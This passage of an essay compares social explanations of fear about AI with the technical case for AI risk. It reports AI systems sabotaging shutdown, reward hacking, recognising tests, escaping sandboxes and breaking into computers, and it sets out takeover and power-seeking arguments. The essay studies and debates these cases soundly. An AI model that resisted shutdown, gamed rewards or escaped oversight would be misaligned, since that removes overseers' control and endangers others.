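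The public has the least direct knowledge of AI and depends most on the press, so moral panic and the appeal of a familiar story may explain more of its concern. Neither explanation is specific to the rich. The 2023 polls gave no sign that chief executives were more afraid of AI than other people, which is also a problem for any explanation based mainly on wealth or high status.

Share prices could be a better test of the advertising claim. After an AI company's executives warn of extinction, its shares should rise relative to the market if investors treat the warning as proof of a powerful product, and fall if they treat it as a sign of lawsuits and delays. Hardly anyone could have run this test while OpenAI and Anthropic were privately owned, but a public sale of Anthropic's shares would make it possible.

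## How these explanations compare with the technical case for AI risk

Moral panic, hype, religion and status are possible explanations for why people believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The actual risk depends on how AI systems work and how well people can control them. Even a complete explanation of the belief would not show how dangerous AI is, much as a historian can explain why Londoners left the city in September 1938 without knowing how many bombers Germany had.

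The technical case for AI risk has four premises:

- AI systems may come to exceed people at most tasks.
- Training does not reliably give a system the aims its developers intend.
- Many different aims would give a system reasons to keep resources and avoid shutdown.
- Developers may fail to notice or correct the problem in time.

If all four are true, people could lose control of machines that plan and persuade better than they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the case most strongly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes their claim that everyone would die if superintelligence were built with "anything remotely like current techniques".

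### Systems more capable than people

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, cites Katja Grace's 2023 survey, in which 2,778 AI researchers together gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Test results are better evidence than forecasts. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the longest software tasks that the best systems could finish half the time. The time a skilled person would need for those tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Rendall and colleagues add that AI agents now do so much of the engineering at AI companies that the technology may already be speeding up its own development.

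Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist, is probably the best-known sceptic. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that current AI was not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and programming, it only repeated what people already knew. He also argued that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so a machine with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

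The limits of current systems are weak evidence about later ones. LeCun's two exceptions, mathematics and programming, matter because AI companies need both to build better AI. His point about gradual progress is stronger, because if systems improve slowly, developers will have more chances to find problems while the systems are still weak.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another prominent sceptic, accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. LeCun has founded a company to build more capable systems by a different method. Both men doubt the timing and the current methods more than they doubt that superintelligence will arrive.

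### Aims that nobody intended

Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning. The system tries something, a person or a program scores the result, and the training software adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what people want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomato plants it could see. The agent learned to block its view by putting a bucket over its head.

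A system can also learn the wrong aim from an accurate score. Another agent in Thorstad's paper learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. During training, an agent that aimed to collect keys would have behaved much like one that aimed to open chests, so researchers could not have told them apart by their scores.

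Something similar has happened in a much larger system. In February 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training only on code, using about 6,000 examples with hidden security flaws. When they asked it selected questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave people, while the original model gave none.

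In 2026 AI agents escaped from closed test environments, and some broke into another company's computers. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of these incidents as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". But breaking into a company because somebody asked for a good score is an example of the problem.

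Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks modern language models understand people too well to make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also points out that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that put slightly too much weight on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. No known case of misalignment comes close to a system that would sacrifice humanity for its aim.

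GPT-4o's answer shows that the model knew what people want. It does not show what a similar system would do with tools and a score to maximise, and the agents of 2026 seem to have known the rules they broke. Thorstad's point about degree is harder to answer, because breaking into a company's computers is very far from disempowering humanity, and nobody knows how to extrapolate from one to the other.

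### Resources and shutdown

An AI system cannot finish any task once someone switches it off, and money and computing power help with almost any task. Systems with different goals may therefore all try to stay on and gain resources, a pattern the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument and stresses that the system would seek to survive only as a means to another goal. It would not need to be conscious or to hate anyone.

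Alexander Turner and his colleagues tried to formalize this in 2021. In a simplified version of their reasoning, an agent's situation can end in ten ways, one of which is shutdown. If the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, it has a one in ten chance of preferring shutdown. With a thousand possible endings, it would prefer to stay on 99.9 per cent of the time. They proved the more general result that for most possible sets of values, the best strategy is to keep options open.

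Thorstad replies that training does not choose values at random. A well-brought-up person is unlikely to rob an old lady who wants to cross the road, even though there are many ways to harm her. He also imagines adding to Turner's model a closed world with a huge number of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The same kind of count implies that most agents would enter this world and never leave. If that is true, developers have an easy way to make a dangerous system harmless, and if it is false, the counting argument does not work.

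Thorstad also separates three claims that people often run together: that power would be useful to many agents, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He says money would be useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The case for catastrophe needs the third and most extreme claim, and he is right that Turner's theorem does not establish it. But his comparison assumes that training gives machines decent values, as a good upbringing does for people, and that is in dispute. Whether machines will resist shutdown therefore depends largely on how well training works.

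Experiments have not settled the matter either. In 2025 Palisade Research gave AI models math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the sabotage stopped when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. This suggests that conflicting instructions confused the model, not that it feared death. But the theory does not require fear, and a system that blocks its own shutdown to finish math problems is doing roughly what the theory predicts.

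LeCun's more basic objection, which he made with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Scientific American* in 2019, is that people want to dominate because of how they evolved, and a machine with no such history would have no such drive. This is a good answer to films about vengeful robots, but it does not address the argument that a machine would seek resources because they are useful for whatever task it had.

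### Whether developers would notice in time

Developers test a system before they release it, monitor its behaviour, and keep risky experiments inside a sandbox, an environment with no route to the outside. The tests are less reliable if the system can recognise them. In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and his colleagues reported that training the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, reduced the proportion of tests in which it took them from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model also became more likely to remark that it was being tested, so part of the improvement may have occurred because it recognised the tests.

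More than 100 experts contributed to a wider review, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). According to the summary in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and some find loopholes in evaluations. The experts also concluded that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control completely but are improving in the relevant areas.

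LeCun considers the agent incidents "totally preventable" and blames sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". If he is right, competent engineers could fix the sandboxes, but some of the richest technology companies in the world had not yet done so. The technical case for AI risk rests on the premise that oversight may fail, and LeCun was describing a case in which it did. His diagnosis supports optimism only if companies learn to build better sandboxes before their systems become much more capable.

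### From loss of control to extinction

Losing control of AI would not necessarily lead to human extinction. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but disagree more about whether extinction would follow. Marcus says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a machine with the motive and the intelligence would kill everyone. He thinks people who expect extinction know very little about how war works.

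Rendall and colleagues argue that if AI caused human extinction, it would most likely be as a by-product of pursuing something else. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared this to people flooding an anthill to build a hydroelectric scheme, with no malice towards the ants. A system could similarly take land, energy or materials that people need to live. But this is an analogy, and Marcus asks for a mechanism. Rendall and colleagues also answer critics who dismiss superintelligence because nobody can imagine it. They point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. That is a good reply to the claim that extinction is impossible, but it gives no reason to think extinction is likely.

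The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the uncertainty explicit in 2021 by estimating the probability of each step in a six-step version of the argument, assuming that the earlier steps had happened. He gave 65 per cent to the claim that powerful, goal-directed systems would be possible and affordable by 2070 and 80 per cent to strong incentives to build them. He gave 40 per cent to the claim that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones, and 65 per cent to such systems seeking power in harmful ways. The last two steps were the disempowerment of humanity, at 40 per cent, and the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe, at 95 per cent. Multiplying them gives:

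0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith's multiplication gives a risk of about 5 per cent, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, objects that such scenarios need a long chain of events, and that the disaster is avoided if any one of them doesn't happen. Multiplying the probabilities takes account of this and still leaves a considerable risk. However, the probabilities are judgements, and a sceptic who halved the two 40 per cent estimates would get 1.3 per cent from the same argument.

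### The genetic fallacy and the debunking argument

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge whether a claim is true only by its origin. Programmers had a financial interest in warning about the Y2K computer fault because they earned a great deal from repairing it, but the fault was in the code.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records three examples of people judging fears about AI by their origins. Some speakers said the public's fear was not a rational assessment because films and novels had conditioned people to feel it. But a person can get an idea from a film and then find good reasons for it. Another argument attributed talk of extinction to men's anxiety about status. The third compared expectations of doom to a new religion, on the grounds that believers make up a mechanism when asked for one. That complaint does bear on whether they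 are right, because it concerns the quality of their argument. Marcus makes much the same point without mentioning religion.

A stronger argument from origins is that if something would have caused a person to believe in AI doom whether or not AI was dangerous, the person's belief is no evidence of danger. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 30 degrees may be right on a hot day, but its reading is no evidence of the temperature because it would be the same in any weather. The philosopher Guy Kahane set out the general form of these debunking explanations in 2011. In that form, a belief is unjustified if its cause does not track the truth and the person has no other grounds for it.

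Bayes's rule shows how much a belief should count as evidence. Let *T* mean that the danger is real and *B* that a particular person believes in it:

odds of *T* after hearing the belief = odds before × P(*B* if *T*) / P(*B* if not *T*)

Suppose a listener puts the probability of the danger at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19, and then hears that a man believes in it. If he was 80 per cent likely to believe in it whether or not it was real, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the listener should stay at 5 per cent. If the listener hears the same from a woman who was 60 per cent likely to believe in the danger if it was real and 20 per cent likely if it was not, the ratio is 3 and the odds rise to 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent.

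A successful debunking explanation therefore removes a reason to believe a claim without giving a reason to believe the opposite, so the listener goes back to 5 per cent, not to zero. It also doesn't weaken any argument that the listener can check independently. Betley's result, for example, would be the same whatever his motives.

The test can also mislead, as an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick shows. A grandmother knows that her grandson is well because she can see him. If he had been ill, the family would have lied to spare her, and she would still have believed that he was well. Her knowledge depends on how she actually came to the belief. Similarly, an engineer may have been convinced by a test she ran herself, even if her worried friends would eventually have persuaded her anyway.

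### An investor, a laboratory head and a critic

When a wealthy investor with no technical training says that AI may destroy humanity, he is probably repeating what other investors told him. He would have heard the same thing from them if the danger were imaginary, so his belief is only weak evidence that it is real. If ten investors all got the idea from one researcher, their agreement adds nothing to the researcher's own opinion. The investor's fear that workers who lose their jobs to AI will turn on the rich is better informed, since he may have seen the business plans of companies that intend to replace them, but he is still guessing how those workers would react.

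The head of an AI laboratory has seen internal test results that outsiders have not, so her fear could be a response to real danger. She also has money at stake, but her critics disagree about whether warnings help or hurt her business. Marcus says that investors put in billions more every time someone shouts that AI will kill everyone. LeCun calls the same warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", and if he is right, a commercial motive cannot explain them.

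Marcus accepts that at least some people at these companies are sincere, but people can sincerely hold a belief that they would hold whether or not it were true. LeCun blames the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long regarded AI as a major danger. He says that its followers in AI laboratories suffer from "paranoia". Since worried people often choose to work on AI safety, a laboratory could be full of them even if its systems were harmless. An outsider would learn more by checking whether they become less worried after a reassuring result than by counting how many of them are worried.

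The debunking argument is more damaging to the belief, which Coxon reported at Anthropic, that a responsible company has to develop powerful AI first. This belief lets people keep their jobs, shares and influence with a clear conscience, so they would have reason to hold it even if their company were no safer than its rivals.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, applies the same kind of explanation to the critics, comparing AI researchers who dismiss the danger with tobacco companies that denied cigarettes caused cancer. Yampolskiy is an AI safety researcher, so his career benefits if people take the danger seriously. An academic critic may also be known as a sceptic and would be embarrassed to change sides. LeCun, who dismisses the case for slowing down, runs a company that competes for investors with the laboratories he criticises.

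Status can explain the critic's view as easily as the believer's. Yampolskiy quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that people may refuse to believe in superintelligence because it would hurt their self-esteem. If a threat to status can lead to both belief and disbelief, it cannot fully explain either.

Explaining why people hold a view does least to discredit it when they publish their reasoning, whether they are critics or believers. Thorstad may enjoy disagreeing with fashionable opinion, but anyone can check whether he is right about what Turner's theorem fails to establish. The investor's belief is easier to dismiss because he offers no reasoning to check.

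### Earlier predictions of doom

Past predictions of the end of the world have been wrong. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) mentions Thomas Malthus's warnings about population, Y2K, and Yudkowsky's own earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. He adds that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger and still be right. Yudkowsky's mistake is a good reason to distrust his dates, but the premises about training and shutdown do not depend on his record.

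A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much a record of failure should count. If *s* out of *n* similar predictions have come true, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a probability of:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

For a list of 200 failed apocalypses, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next prediction a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5 per cent. But the result depends on which predictions count as similar. Yudkowsky and Soares point instead to dangers that people ignored, including leaded petrol and the reactor at Chornobyl. If, hypothetically, six out of ten specialist warnings about particular technologies had proved correct, the rule would give 7 in 12, or about 58 per cent.

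Neither comparison fits well. Most of the 200 prophecies were about the end of the world, but they were based on scripture, numerology or comets rather than experiments on the thing feared. The specialist warnings were based on the right kind of evidence but were about much smaller disasters. The record of failed apocalypses is a reason to start with a low estimate of the danger from AI, but it doesn't justify ignoring evidence about AI itself.

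Some fears also came true, as they did for Russian landowners after 1917. In other cases people prevented the disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in aerosol sprays and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. From 1987 onward, governments agreed to phase out the gases, and the layer has begun to recover. Someone who counted only the disasters that happened might mistake the chemists' warning for another false alarm.

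People can mistake a long run of luck for safety. Rendall and colleagues regard the eventual failure of nuclear deterrence as a statistical near-certainty, and think that governments have become complacent because it has not failed yet. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the world would have a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for eighty years, and about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one for 300. Their near-certainty assumes that the yearly risk will not fall towards zero, but better treaties or safer weapons could reduce it.

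A historian could never find a past extinction of humanity, whether the risk was high or low, because nobody would have survived to look for it. The absence of past extinctions therefore seems to be weaker evidence of safety than, for example, the absence of past volcanic eruptions in a valley. Philosophers disagree about how large a correction this requires. Prophets who predicted the end by a date that has passed were still simply wrong, and the correction matters much less for wars and plagues, which leave survivors to write about them. Humanity's long survival does suggest that the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids is small in any one century, but it provides little evidence about the risk from machines that did not exist until recently.

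### What a bunker could do

A refuge is most useful in a disaster that its owner can wait out. Riots end, most fallout decays within weeks, and epidemics subside. If a hostile system more capable than people took control, there would be no obvious time when the owner could safely come out. The system would have plenty of time to find him, and he would depend on air filters, generators and stored food that nobody could replace.

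| Threat | What a bunker or remote estate offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Civil unrest | Distance and walls | Guards may turn on the owner |
| Nuclear war | Shielding from fallout | The owner may not get there in time |
| A pandemic, natural or man-made | Isolation | Someone may arrive infected |
| A long failure of power and supplies | Stored food, water and electricity | Stocks run out |
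| Takeover by a hostile AI system | A short delay at best | There may be nothing to wait for |

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no billionaire could survive an AI whose goal was to kill everyone. This is nearly true by definition, because the essay assumes that the AI would leave no survivors and would be intelligent enough to succeed. Waiting for the danger to pass might fail even without such a strong assumption, because a system that used up what people need to live, though its goals had nothing to do with them, might never stop.

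AI could cause a disaster without taking over. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish between systems that pursue their own aims and people who misuse AI, for example to design a deadlier virus. A remote house with its own supplies could help a family survive a man-made epidemic or a cyberattack on the power grid. Someone who fears AI could therefore have a sensible reason to buy such a house, if they expect a disaster that some people will survive.

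Other people expect no survivors. On 1 April 2022, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky and Soares run, published a post announcing that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that the post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but it said that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem. Someone who believed that would have little reason to spend their savings on a shelter.

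A person who expects an AI takeover may thus be no more likely to buy a bunker than a person who fears riots, and perhaps less likely. Owning a bunker is therefore weak evidence that someone expects an AI takeover, and not owning one is equally weak evidence that an AI researcher is insincere. Some owners, however, may be vaguely afraid of AI and have bought a bunker because one was for sale, without thinking through whether it would help.

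### What sociology can add

Explanations of belief cannot show whether a machine would resist shutdown, but they can help explain which dangers people study. Thorstad points out that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risks, received more than $600 million, nearly all of it from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. When a danger worries someone with a large fortune, their money can pay for researchers, conferences and lobbyists within a few years, while work on a danger that mainly affects poor people may have to wait for a government grant, however good the evidence is.

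Marcus estimates that people who expect AI doom have received close to a billion dollars altogether, and he complains that none of the safety work they sponsored has produced a demonstrated solution. That is a large sum for a campaign, but Swoboda and colleagues cite $25.2 billion in generative AI investment in a single year, nearly eight times the 2022 amount. They find no evidence for the critics' claim that talk of extinction caused that growth.

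Researchers' interests can distort the technical evidence too. A company may publish a test its model passed and withhold one it failed, while a safety organisation may publicise frightening results more than dull ones. A sociologist who knew each study's funder and which studies went unpublished could correct for some of this distortion. The correction could make AI look safer or more dangerous.

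Technical accounts also tend to leave out how people will react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes over the economy, culture and government without resistance. He expects strong opposition and serious social conflict, and thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major disruption before the technology arrives. If he is right, the fear of unemployed crowds that investors described in 2016 may be more realistic than some technical scenarios, though opposition might slow AI down and make it safer.

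Beliefs about AI can also change how dangerous it is. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. An AI race could begin the same way. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, but many American politicians and executives say a race is under way. If each country speeds up because it believes the other is racing, both will have less time for testing, and developers will be less likely to notice a misaligned system in time.

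Sociologists have also studied how competent organisations overlook warnings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing seven people. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights, but the shuttle came back safely each time, and they gradually came to accept the risk. An AI company could do the same with agents that keep escaping from their sandboxes without causing a disaster. Anyone judging whether oversight will fail would therefore need to examine how the company treats near misses, as well as how its software works.
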